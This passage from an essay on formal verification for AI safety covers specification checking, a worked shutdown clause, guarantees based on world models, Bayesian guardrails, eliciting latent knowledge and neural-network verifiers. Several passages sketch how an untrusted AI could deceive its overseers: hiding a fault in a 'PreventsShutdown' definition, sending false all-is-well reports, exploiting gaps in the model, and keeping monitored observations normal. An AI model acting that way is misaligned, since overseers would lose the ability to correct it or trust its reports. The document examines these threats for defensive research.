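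Certificates are good for exposing hidden conditions. Suppose an AI proves that it obeys shutdown requests, but only by assuming that its network connection is working. If someone then asks it to prove the simpler statement that it obeys every shutdown request, it can't derive this from its theorem, and the failure reveals the missing condition.

Certificates are less good at showing what a specification leaves out. The statement 2 + 2 = 4 follows from any specification, so a certificate can be correct and contain almost no information about the specification. The reader has to notice what is missing and understand the terms the certificate uses. If "shut down" is defined incorrectly, a short certificate that uses the term has the same fault. Hickey's project contained 1,884 lines of certificates for its compiler and other systems work, but Hickey did not measure how well people understood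 them.

### When one AI writes, restates and proves the specification

A model that misreads a requirement when writing a specification may misread it the same way when checking it. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong. Even if it also approved all of the roughly 336 correct ones it had written, about one in eight of the specifications it approved would have been wrong.

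A proof does not correct a model's misreading of the requirements, because the model proves its program against that misreading. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) has models write both the specification and the program for 400 problems. It finds that also checking whether the specification covers the requirements reveals failures that checking the program against the specification misses. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Sergey, 2026) therefore recommends testing a specification automatically and rejecting a bad one before any AI writes code for it.

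The evidence on restatement is more reassuring. When Amster and colleagues used Gemini 3.7 Flash for both steps, their results changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. But simple rules had produced most of the faults there. An AI trying to get a bad specification approved could test many versions on a copy of itself and submit one that the copy restated favourably. It might put the fault deep inside a definition called "PreventsShutdown" and rely on the restating model to repeat the name. It could also supply an explanation that omits one condition. Explanations like that made the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment more confident.

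People can safely accept a claim from an untrusted AI only if they can check it. If the AI says that a specification permits some bad behaviour and gives an example, people can run the example, so the AI's motives don't matter. Its motives also don't matter when it supplies a certificate that the kernel has checked. But if the AI says that it looked for bad behaviour and found none, people have only its word. It therefore makes sense to let many AIs look for flaws in a specification, including the AI that wrote it, but not to treat a lack of reported flaws as evidence that the specification is sound.

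People also need to prevent the AI that writes the specification from revising the original English requirement. Otherwise, it can make the two agree by changing either one.

### One clause about shutdown

Suppose people want a guarantee that "the system never prevents its own shutdown". The formal theories of corrigibility treat shutdown as part of a larger design, but this single clause is enough to show what each method can find. A first attempt in temporal logic might be

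always (press ⇒ eventually off)

Here "press" means that the system receives a signal from its shutdown button, and "off" means that its main program is not running. The seven methods expose six different problems, since testing and certificates both reveal the missing time limit:

| Method | Case that it exposes | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on examples | The system switches off a year after the press | Set a limit of ten seconds |
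| Animation | The system switches off, then starts itself again | Require it to stay off until a person restarts it |
| Vacuity check | The system has cut the button's cable, so no signal ever arrives | Require the button to stay connected |
| Mutation | Engineers delete the code that stops the system's helper programs, and the proof still succeeds | Count the system as off only when its helpers have stopped |
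| Structured review | The owner orders a shutdown by message instead of using the button | List everything that counts as an order |
| Blind restatement | The restatement covers only what happens after a press, while "never prevents" also covers what happens before | Add rules about the time before a press |
| Simplified certificate | "If someone presses at noon, the system is off ten seconds later" does not follow | Set a limit of ten seconds |

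After these repairs, with "press" now covering every kind of order and "off" covering the helpers, the clause might read

always connected ∧ always (press ⇒ within 10 seconds (off W restart))

The symbol W stands for a weaker "until". The system stays off until a person restarts it, and if nobody does, it stays off forever. With the ordinary "until", the formula would require somebody to restart the system eventually. Most of the students who reasoned aloud for Greenman and colleagues misunderstood this point.

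The new clause is too strong, because a cleaner might unplug the button and no AI can guarantee that this will never happen. So the attempt to prove that the system satisfies the clause will fail, and people will find the mistake. They can change the clause to say that the system itself never disconnects the button.

Gaps in a specification are harder to find. Suppose the system sends its operators false reports that all is well, so they never want to press the shutdown button. The shutdown clause still holds. A vacuity check may not flag this, because the operators could still press the button and the system would then switch off. Mutation could produce a version of the program that sends false reports, and that version would pass. But it would be one of thousands of changes that rightly have no effect on whether the shutdown clause holds, and an engineer sorting through them might well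 discard it as irrelevant. A reviewer who knew the 2015 conditions for corrigibility would think of this case, because those conditions include a separate one against manipulating and deceiving the programmers.

Earlier failures suggest where to look for the cases that nobody would think to test, though we can't list them. The designers of the Greenland warning system had not considered the moon, and the early proofs about Wi-Fi had left out how two parts of the protocol worked together. In both cases, something that mattered was missing from the formal description. The automatic methods can't supply a missing concept, such as the operators' beliefs or a copy of the AI on another company's computers, because they use only the terms already in the description. Tests assign values to "press" and "off", an animator moves between states described in those terms, and a vacuity check determines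 whether "press" ever happens.

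## How far a guarantee about a model of the world holds in the world

A clause about harm to people needs a much larger description than the shutdown clause did, because its world model must include whatever could turn an AI's action into an injury. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that nobody will have such models in time for the dangers that matter most. Steve Omohundro, whose plan for provably safe systems was one of the main proposals Dickson criticized, replied at length in the same discussion.

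### Five objections and the replies

Dickson first objects that proofs are about symbols, so they can guarantee at best a rough approximation of what a machine will do. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 percent of the failure risk of a Mars mission, so proofs that removed all of the software risk would still leave about 80 percent of the total.

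Omohundro replied that engineers build bridges from explicit rules and tables of material properties, and very few fall down, so a proof that a design follows the rules would be worth having. Another participant pointed out that the rules are written for designers who want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and exploit the gaps. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, and called for proofs that cover every attack that a specified class of adversaries could make.

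Dickson's argument is stronger, because such a proof needs a model that includes the attacks. Omohundro's own example, Rowhammer, shows how hard it is to build one. A program that repeatedly reads certain memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells and so extract secret keys. The usual digital description of a memory chip omits this effect, so a security proof based on it could be valid even though an attacker could still extract the key.

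Omohundro also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. That theory is hard to apply. In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down a bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A participant asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The calculation is impossible from basic physics and trivial from a circuit diagram, where power sources are assumed never to fail. Omohundro conceded that proofs can't prevent physical failures in general, and asked for accurate limits on their probability and the damage they do. Those limits have to come partly from records of how often generators fail.

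The second objection concerns complexity. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, we would have to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Omohundro replied that nobody needs to make this prediction, because a DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence that a government database or a committee had not cryptographically signed. The proof would only have to show that the synthesiser refuses unsigned sequences.

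This is Omohundro's best reply, and it works by changing the theorem to "the machine makes only signed sequences". That is a claim about a device, and the committee still has to judge which sequences are harmless. People can't prove a similar theorem about an AI that gives advice or designs its successor, because they have no list of approved outputs. One participant gave the pure software example of proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of innocent requests. The proof would need a description of bugs that nobody has found.

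Third, Dickson says that even a perfect model is useless without detailed data about the starting state. Google's scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain in 2024 and needed 1.4 petabytes to store it. Omohundro's reply to a related worry, about chaotic systems, applies here too. We can often prove limits on a system without predicting its path. For a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, the energy

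E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, so the distance *x* from the resting point can never exceed √(2E/k). To use this, we need only an upper limit on the energy. Dickson's demand for complete data is therefore too strong. But the result assumes that nobody pushes the weight, and nobody knows of a comparable conserved quantity for a crowd or an electorate.

Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but his fourth objection was that it would transform modelling only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Omohundro agreed that timing was the biggest challenge and put his hope in AI provers. The machine-checked mathematics of 2026 has justified that hope, but it is weaker evidence about modelling, since proving the Riemann hypothesis, for example, requires no model of the world. According to Ammann's 2026 plan for ARIA, a common language for modelling physical, random and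 software systems still has to be developed.

Finally, a proof about a DNA synthesiser does not establish that a given machine is the one described in the proof. Dickson thinks people would need to inspect the machine continually, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to check. Omohundro proposes recording the history of every component and building hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. These measures would help, but each depends on a further physical claim, such as that a sensor will detect the tampering. Ammann lists as an open problem how outsiders can know that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question".

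Omohundro said in the discussion that the aim was to protect infrastructure, and that formal methods would not deliver every safety property one might want. He and Dickson are close to agreement on that narrower aim. But relying on an alignment solution requires the kind of claim that Dickson doubts.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be so, but the accurate model could be inside the AI, in a form people can't read. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage because people can argue about an assumption they can see, though the assumption may still be false.

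### One in a million, if the model is right

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what a calculated risk is worth when the calculation may rest on a mistake. In the case of a world model,

P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × P(model right) + P(harm | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

where "wrong" means wrong in a way that matters to the result. Suppose an AI proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million according to the model, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong. If we know nothing about what happens in that case, we have to allow for certain harm:

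0.000001 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01

The overall limit is about 1 percent, ten thousand times weaker than the figure on the certificate. The table shows how that limit changes when people improve one thing at a time.

| Improvement | Proved limit | Chance the model is wrong | Chance of harm if it is | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 1% | 100% | 1.0001% |
| Stronger proof | 1 in a billion | 1% | 100% | 1.0000% |
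| Better model | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 100% | 0.0101% |
| Protection if the model fails | 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | 0.0101% |
| Better model and protection | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0002% |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger barely reduces the overall risk. To bring that risk close to one in a million, people have to reduce the product of the third and fourth columns to about that size, and they have to estimate the values in both columns from experience and judgement.

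Ord and colleagues identify three kinds of mistake: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or someone may have miscalculated. A proof checker nearly eliminates miscalculation, which is valuable. One analysis of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth put the risk below two in a billion per year after about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far higher than the estimated risk. A proof checker could check the algebra in those steps, but not the choices about what to include in the model.

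Such choices have gone wrong in serious work. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The designers understood the theory, and a proof assistant would have accepted a proof, based on their model, that the yield could not exceed 8 megatons.

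Max Tegmark, later Omohundro's co-author, and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the collider's safety argument after it had been running for five years. Physicists were reassured because the Earth had survived similar natural collisions, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and estimated an even lower risk, though nobody could have counted on that beforehand.

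The problem is worse with an untrusted AI, because the AI chooses which plan to submit. It can search for a plan that exploits a gap in the model, just as it could search for a bug in a proof checker, even if other plans would rarely hit that gap. An AI that doesn't intend harm might also choose a harmful plan if the plan looks good only because the model leaves out the harm.

### Proving safety in many models at once

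One remedy is to require the proof to hold in every model in a set. Suppose a delivery robot takes two seconds to cross a pavement, and the nearest pedestrian is 6 metres away. If the models allow people to move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, the pedestrian can cover at most 4 metres in that time, so the crossing is provably safe without any prediction of what the pedestrian will do. If the models also include runners at 5 metres per second, the pedestrian could cover 10 metres and the proof fails. The robot then has to wait until the nearest person is more than 10 metres away, which may never happen on a busy street.

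A larger set of models makes the guarantee safer but the robot less useful. It also doesn't help with anything that all the models omit. If none of them includes a cyclist travelling at 8 metres per second, a hundred models cover that case no better than one. If there is a 1 percent chance that the real world behaves worse than every model in the set, the overall limit on the chance of failure is still about 1 percent.

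Adding models that would fail for different reasons is therefore more valuable. Ord and colleagues give an example from the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists argued that any black hole it made would evaporate at once. In case that theory was wrong, they also argued that cosmic rays would have made the same black holes in dense stars, and that if these black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed the stars, which still exist. The second argument doesn't depend on evaporation, so both would have to fail for there to be any danger.

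Ammann wants ARIA's modelling language to express both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. Engineers could then describe the pedestrian without inventing probabilities for each direction. As of May 2026, this was an aim of the programme.

### Watching for signs that the model is wrong

A second remedy is to check the model's predictions against observations while the system runs. ARIA's plan describes a system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and a certificate that covers the three together. If the observations stop fitting the model, the backup takes over.

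Suppose a valve in a water plant sticks once in 100 operations on average, but only once in 10,000 in the engineers' model of the plant. Over 500 operations they should see about five failures instead of the expected 0.05, so they will soon know that something is wrong. That is early enough if a stuck valve only wastes some water, but too late if the first one floods a town. Monitoring is good for catching errors that cause small problems before they do serious damage, but catastrophes may come without such warnings.

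If there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong, and the monitor and backup prevent harm in 90 percent of those cases, the overall limit on the chance of harm falls to about 0.1 percent. To lower it to about one in a million, they would have to prevent harm in 99.99 percent of those cases.

The backup also has to be safe when the model is wrong, so the proof of its safety can't rely on the part of the model that failed. A self-driving car can usually pull over, but an AI that runs a power grid can't just stop, and nobody can recall a design for a successor AI once people have trained and copied the successor. An AI that knows what the monitor looks for may be able to keep the observations normal while it does something else. Ammann's plan presents run-time monitoring as one of several layers of defence, and as a capability that ARIA wants developed.

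### Using the most cautious plausible theory

People could also let the data decide which models to take seriously. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that considers many theories of the world and blocks an action if a plausible theory predicts too much harm. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates it as observations arrive. Suppose three theories are left:

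| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 5% | 0.0045 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.0090 |

Adding up the products gives an average risk of 1.44 percent, so a guardrail with a limit of 2 percent would allow the action. If C is true, this is a serious mistake, because the risk is actually 90 percent. Bengio and colleagues' first rule instead uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product, which here is C. They prove that, after enough observations, the chosen theory's prediction is at least as high as the true risk.

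The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that the listed theories are all different and can be numbered, and that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The last assumption is unrealistic, as Bengio and colleagues accept, because an AI that acts on the world changes what it will observe next. The theorem shows that some number of observations is enough, but it does not give the number.

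Their second theorem drops it. Rank the theories from most to least probable, and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the total for itself and everything above it. The guardrail then uses the worst prediction among the theories it has kept. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ this worst prediction never falls below the true risk, however long the system runs. With α at 5 percent, the guardrail keeps A and B and puts the risk at 5 percent. With α at 0.5 percent, it keeps C as well and puts the risk at 90 percent.

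To choose α, people need to know how much prior probability they gave to a theory they can't identify. If it was one in a million and they want 99 percent confidence, α has to be below one in 100 million. A theory only slightly more probable than that can then block an action, and for most useful actions, some such theory will probably predict disaster.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten possible actions. An agent earns rewards whose sizes it has to learn, but a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large α, it rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. With values in between, the agent did about as well as it did under a guardrail that used the average risk, and sometimes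 it earned less reward and caused more explosions. The true theory was always among the 1,024 or fewer that the agent considered, so the experiment did not test the theorem's most doubtful assumption, that the agent's theories include the true one.

If the true theory is not among those considered, there is no guarantee, so the estimated chance that the model is wrong should include this possibility. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to compute these probabilities for realistic theories, and how to stop the AI that proposes actions from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

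In July 2026 Bengio and others published a design for a network that would supply such probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proves, under assumptions about training, that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* a thousand, the limit would be one in a million. But the theorem measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the training data. The paper says its theorems do not settle whether those probabilities reflect the real hazards. It also gives requirements for preparing the data, but no finished algorithm for doing so.

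LawZero, the Montreal organisation behind the design, expects it to check for and block harmful actions by other AI systems. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

### Which variable means that a person is hurt

An AI may be able to write a far more accurate world model than people can. People would still have to know which of the model's variables stands for "a person is hurt", because the theorem is about that variable.

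In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, described this problem with a diamond in a vault. An AI operates the vault's defences, and its owners watch the diamond through a camera. The AI can predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the owners choose a sequence that leads to a picture of a safe diamond. One such sequence lets a thief take the diamond and put a screen showing the old view in front of the camera. The AI's internal model may represent the theft, but the owners see only the picture.

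The owners could train a second system to read the AI's internal model and answer the question "Is the diamond there?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. Two very different systems would pass:

| What happened | Reports what the AI's model represents | Reports what a person watching would believe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes the diamond in view of the camera | No | No |
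| Thief takes it and puts up a screen | No | Yes |

The two systems differ only in the last row, a case the owners can't label correctly. A scale under the diamond would expose this thief, but a thief who also left a stone of the same weight would recreate the problem.

A proof can hide the same mistake. Suppose an AI writes a model with a million variables and labels one of them "injured". In all the data, the variable is 1 exactly when someone is hurt, but it really tracks whether a hospital has recorded an injury. The AI then proves that

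P(injured = 1) ≤ 0.000001

A plan that hurts people and keeps them away from hospital could satisfy the theorem. Every proof-checking kernel would accept the proof, and a reader who trusted the label would find nothing wrong with the theorem's statement.

Bengio and colleagues analyse nearly this case. They compare a theory in which the variable means that harm has occurred with one in which it means that somebody has recorded harm. The data cannot favour either theory while the records are accurate, but they favour the wrong one after the first false record. A guardrail with a small enough α would probably still take both theories into account until then. If the right theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. This improves on trusting a single label, but somebody has to make sure that the right theory is among those the guardrail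 considers.

The 2026 design is meant to keep the two meanings apart in the data. It stores "the guard wrote that the diamond is in the vault" as a fact about the guard, and treats "the diamond is in the vault" as a separate statement whose truth the network has to estimate. The network must also explain its estimates in ordinary language that people can inspect. The paper accepts that this does not fully solve the problem, because a network could hold beliefs that it can't put into words. It argues that its safety theorem doesn't need a full solution, since a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. That argument doesn't cover a misreading that the network shares with the ideal reasoner. If the ideal reasoner took "hurt" to mean "recorded as hurt", a network that copied it perfectly would count as accurate.

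People could instead define the important terms themselves and leave the rest of the model to the AI. They might define "hurt" in terms of broken bones, blood loss and oxygen levels. They would then have to find the variable for blood oxygen in the AI's model and check it against sensor readings, which a plan could also falsify.

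## Whether proofs can be found for neural networks

Even with the right specification and a good world model, people might have no proof that a particular network meets the specification. The skill at finding proofs shown in the mathematics of 2026 would help only if there is a proof short enough to write down, and a fact about billions of trained parameters may have no explanation shorter than the calculation itself.

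### What current verifiers prove

A neural-network verifier takes a trained network Φ, a set of inputs X and a set of unacceptable outputs S. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the task, the verifier tries to show that

∀ x ∈ X. Φ(x) ∉ S

Typically, X contains one photograph and every version of it in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount, and S contains every output that gives the picture a different label.

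The verifier can't run the network on every picture in X, so it works out limits that hold for the whole set and carries them through the network one layer at a time. A common kind of artificial neuron, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose *x* is between −1 and 1, and the output is *y* = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each term is between 0 and 1, so the crudest method concludes only that *y* is at most 2. Better verifiers keep track of how each term depends on *x*. On this range,

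ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding these gives *y* ≤ 1, which is exactly right.

Other verifiers use zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a central point plus a list of directions, and we may move up to one unit forwards or backwards along each direction. Two neurons that depend on the same input share a direction, so the verifier accounts for how they change together.

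If the limits are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem, for example into *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0, where each ReLU is a straight line. Splitting on 50 neurons could produce 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. The problem is NP-hard, so every known method takes exponentially long on some networks.

Developers of these tools compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July results of thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table shows how the winner, α,β-CROWN, did on five of the thirty sets of problems. A claim counts as refuted if the tool found an input that makes it false.

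| What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises objects in photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorts small pictures into 100 kinds | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Keeps a simulated drone stable | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

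No network in the competition's 2026 edition has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than VGGNet16, which was added in 2022. Some openly released language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Transformers, the design behind language models, are also harder to verify than older image networks. One set of problems uses transformers with only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, which its designers simplified to make verification feasible.

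The sentence classifiers come closest to a safety question about language. One has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew a box around the resulting numbers, and had the tools try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. In most of the boxes, the classifier gave a wrong answer somewhere. A successful proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

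Researchers have also begun to prove things about parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guarantees about attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier word) in GPT-2. The guarantees cover single early layers, for inputs close to a few sample texts. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and most of the results are for a version with 124 million parameters.

The tools are improving. Eight teams took part in the 2025 competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Vibecheck, a tool that a small team built in two months with the AI programmer Claude Code, came second in 2026 and gave no wrong answers. But eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. These verifiers are large programs, and the competition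 does not yet require them to produce a proof that a small checker could verify. Ladner and colleagues call that a longer-term goal.

### Hatfield-Dodds's case

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and likes formal verification as one method among several. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues against three more ambitious hopes for it.

The first hope is to verify AI models directly. Hatfield-Dodds calls a model with a few billion parameters "very small" and says that even this is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The 2026 competition supports this, since three billion parameters is more than 20 times as many as VGGNet16 has.

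The talk also objects that many proofs treat a computer's numbers as real numbers. Computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, so the order of a calculation matters:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, but the software that runs a network rounds its calculations, so an output close to a threshold can land on either side of it depending on the software. Hatfield-Dodds and Ladner and colleagues agree that this is a real difficulty, but Hatfield-Dodds overstates it by calling conclusions that ignore it "completely irrelevant". If a proof shows that the right label wins by 0.5, and rounding can change the result by at most 0.01, the conclusion still holds. One tool in the competition, PyRAT, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The worst-case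 rounding error grows with the number of operations, so for a very large network it may exceed the margin.

The second hope is to prove an AI safe according to a model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

The third hope is that AI will write verified tools for people to use instead of general AI. This includes the plan to export a network's knowledge into proved code. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to beat ordinary software at the tasks machine learning does best, so people would still use some networks and face their risks. A tool can also very easily become an agent if someone repeatedly asks it which action would be best and has a robot carry out each answer. A proof that the tool's code meets its specification would still be valid, but it wouldn't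 cover what the robot does.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test for what arbitrary programs compute. It doesn't cover a single pass through a neural network, because the pass always ends after a fixed number of steps. But a language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back can in theory imitate any program if it has unlimited room to write, so the theorem applies to it.

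Real models limit the length of text they accept, so in principle someone could try every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every input. It concludes that practical verification needs sets of inputs with a structure the verifier can use, such as all texts that follow a certain grammar.

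Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all three of these properties:

1. Soundness: it certifies only aligned systems.
2. Generality: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers every possible input.
3. Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

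A sound and general procedure for verifying neural networks would answer every verification question correctly, including the NP-hard ones, so it can't always be fast unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe.

Agarwal also makes two weaker arguments. The first is that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, so two systems might agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. This is true of testing, but a verifier can also read the network's weights. The proof that *y* ≤ 1 covered infinitely many inputs in one line of algebra.

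The other argument is that two networks with identical outputs on every input can differ in whether they are aligned, because their internal workings differ. But most of the cited evidence concerns networks whose outputs match only on their training data. The argument also conflicts with another of the theorem's conditions, that alignment depends only on what a system computes. The conclusion doesn't depend on either argument, so it still stands.

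Neither Rice's theorem nor Agarwal's result rules out a proof about a particular system, because a proof checker can reject aligned systems that lack one. When it accepts a system, its guarantee can still cover every possible input. Agarwal accepts that certification is possible if people tolerate some wrongful rejections. Nayebi's proof that no program can recognise every corrigible agent does not rule out proofs about particular agents either. Designers can therefore build systems with a proof in mind.

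The competition gives some idea of what this costs. One set of problems uses networks that their makers had trained to be provably resistant to small changes in a picture. The percentages below are for one of the network designs, on a standard collection of small pictures in which brightness runs from 0 to 255:

| Largest change to any pixel | Pictures labelled correctly | Pictures with a proof that the correct label is stable |
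|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 84% | 66% |
| 8 levels | 57% | 35% |

Ordinary networks label well over 90 percent of these pictures correctly. Proving even a very modest property therefore means using a considerably less accurate network, and accuracy falls further as the property gets stronger.

### Shorter proofs need more understanding

Most verifiers use a network's architecture and weights, but no account of how the network does its job. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such an account makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. They then wrote programs that calculate a score C(M) from the weights of a model M, and proved that for every model of this design

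C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

Running C on one model gives a guaranteed minimum for that model's accuracy. The record of that run makes up nearly all of the proof's length.

The models turned out to work simply. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest dominates, and they copy whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues built 102 kinds of proof that used this account to different degrees. Four of them show the pattern:

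| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Treat the model's parts separately and check only simplified inputs | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of the number | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Also replace attention with a simple approximation throughout | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

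The last column measures how much of the model's behaviour someone would still have to look up if the account were correct. Shorter proofs generally left less of that behaviour unexplained.

The guarantees get weaker because the account is only approximately true. The weights also contain small irregularities in which nobody has found a pattern, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. A hundred independent errors of 0.01 usually add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could follow for why such errors don't build up in practice. That leaves open whether an AI could find a short explanation that people can't follow.

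These results suggest that proving something about a network still requires understanding it. Without any understanding, the only proof was to try every input, which is infeasible for a language model. But the understanding need not be human. An AI that could analyse the network well enough could write a proof based on its mechanism, and a checker could accept it without any person understanding the mechanism or the proof.

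Progress since 2024 has been slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) recounts that in a follow-up experiment on networks trained to do simple algebra, a more detailed account gave a stronger guarantee at the same length. It also addresses the main bottleneck, which was that people had to write a new kind of proof for every model and task. It starts from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in all of a network's layers as a combination of shared features. If *e*ₗ is the largest possible error in this description at layer *l*, then

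eₗ ≤ Kₗ eₗ₋₁ + dₗ

where *K*ₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and *d*ₗ is the new error that it adds. If every layer could double a difference, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 over ten layers. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful limits for some single layers but none for the whole model.

Compact proofs may still help people understand networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to grade any explanation of a network for accuracy and simplicity, since a better explanation gives a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof.

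### Certificates that are hard to find and easy to check

A certificate can reduce the claim that nothing will go wrong in a system over a million steps to a claim about one step. Suppose a network controls the heating in a room that is *x* degrees from its target temperature, and at the next step the difference will be 0.8*x* + *u*, where *u* is the network's adjustment. If a verifier shows that *u* is between −1 and 1 whenever *x* is between −5 and 5, a room that starts in that range can never leave it, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. Finding a suitable range, which serves as the certificate, may require a search, but checking it takes only one line of arithmetic and a proven limit on the network's output.

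In harder cases, an AI can train a second network to act as the certificate. Many of these certificates are Lyapunov functions, quantities that fall at every step until the system settles, as a swinging pendulum loses energy until it hangs still. Ammann doubts that anyone could write a proof by hand that a network keeps a power grid stable, and wants AI to search for certificates that a small checker can verify.

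So far this works for small systems. The 2026 competition included certificates for control tasks with two to six changing quantities and networks of up to 4,000 parameters, and three tools settled all 12 claims. Two tools settled all 80 claims about the drone. But the drone's motion in these problems came from another small network trained to imitate the real equations, so the proofs apply only to that imitation.

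For an AI that gives advice, somebody would have to include the conversation and the person having it among the changing quantities and define which of their states are safe, and training a better certificate does neither.

### Giving up certainty

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported Gross and colleagues' work, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". ARC instead wants to use a network's weights to estimate how often it will do something catastrophic, and then train the network until the estimate is low enough.

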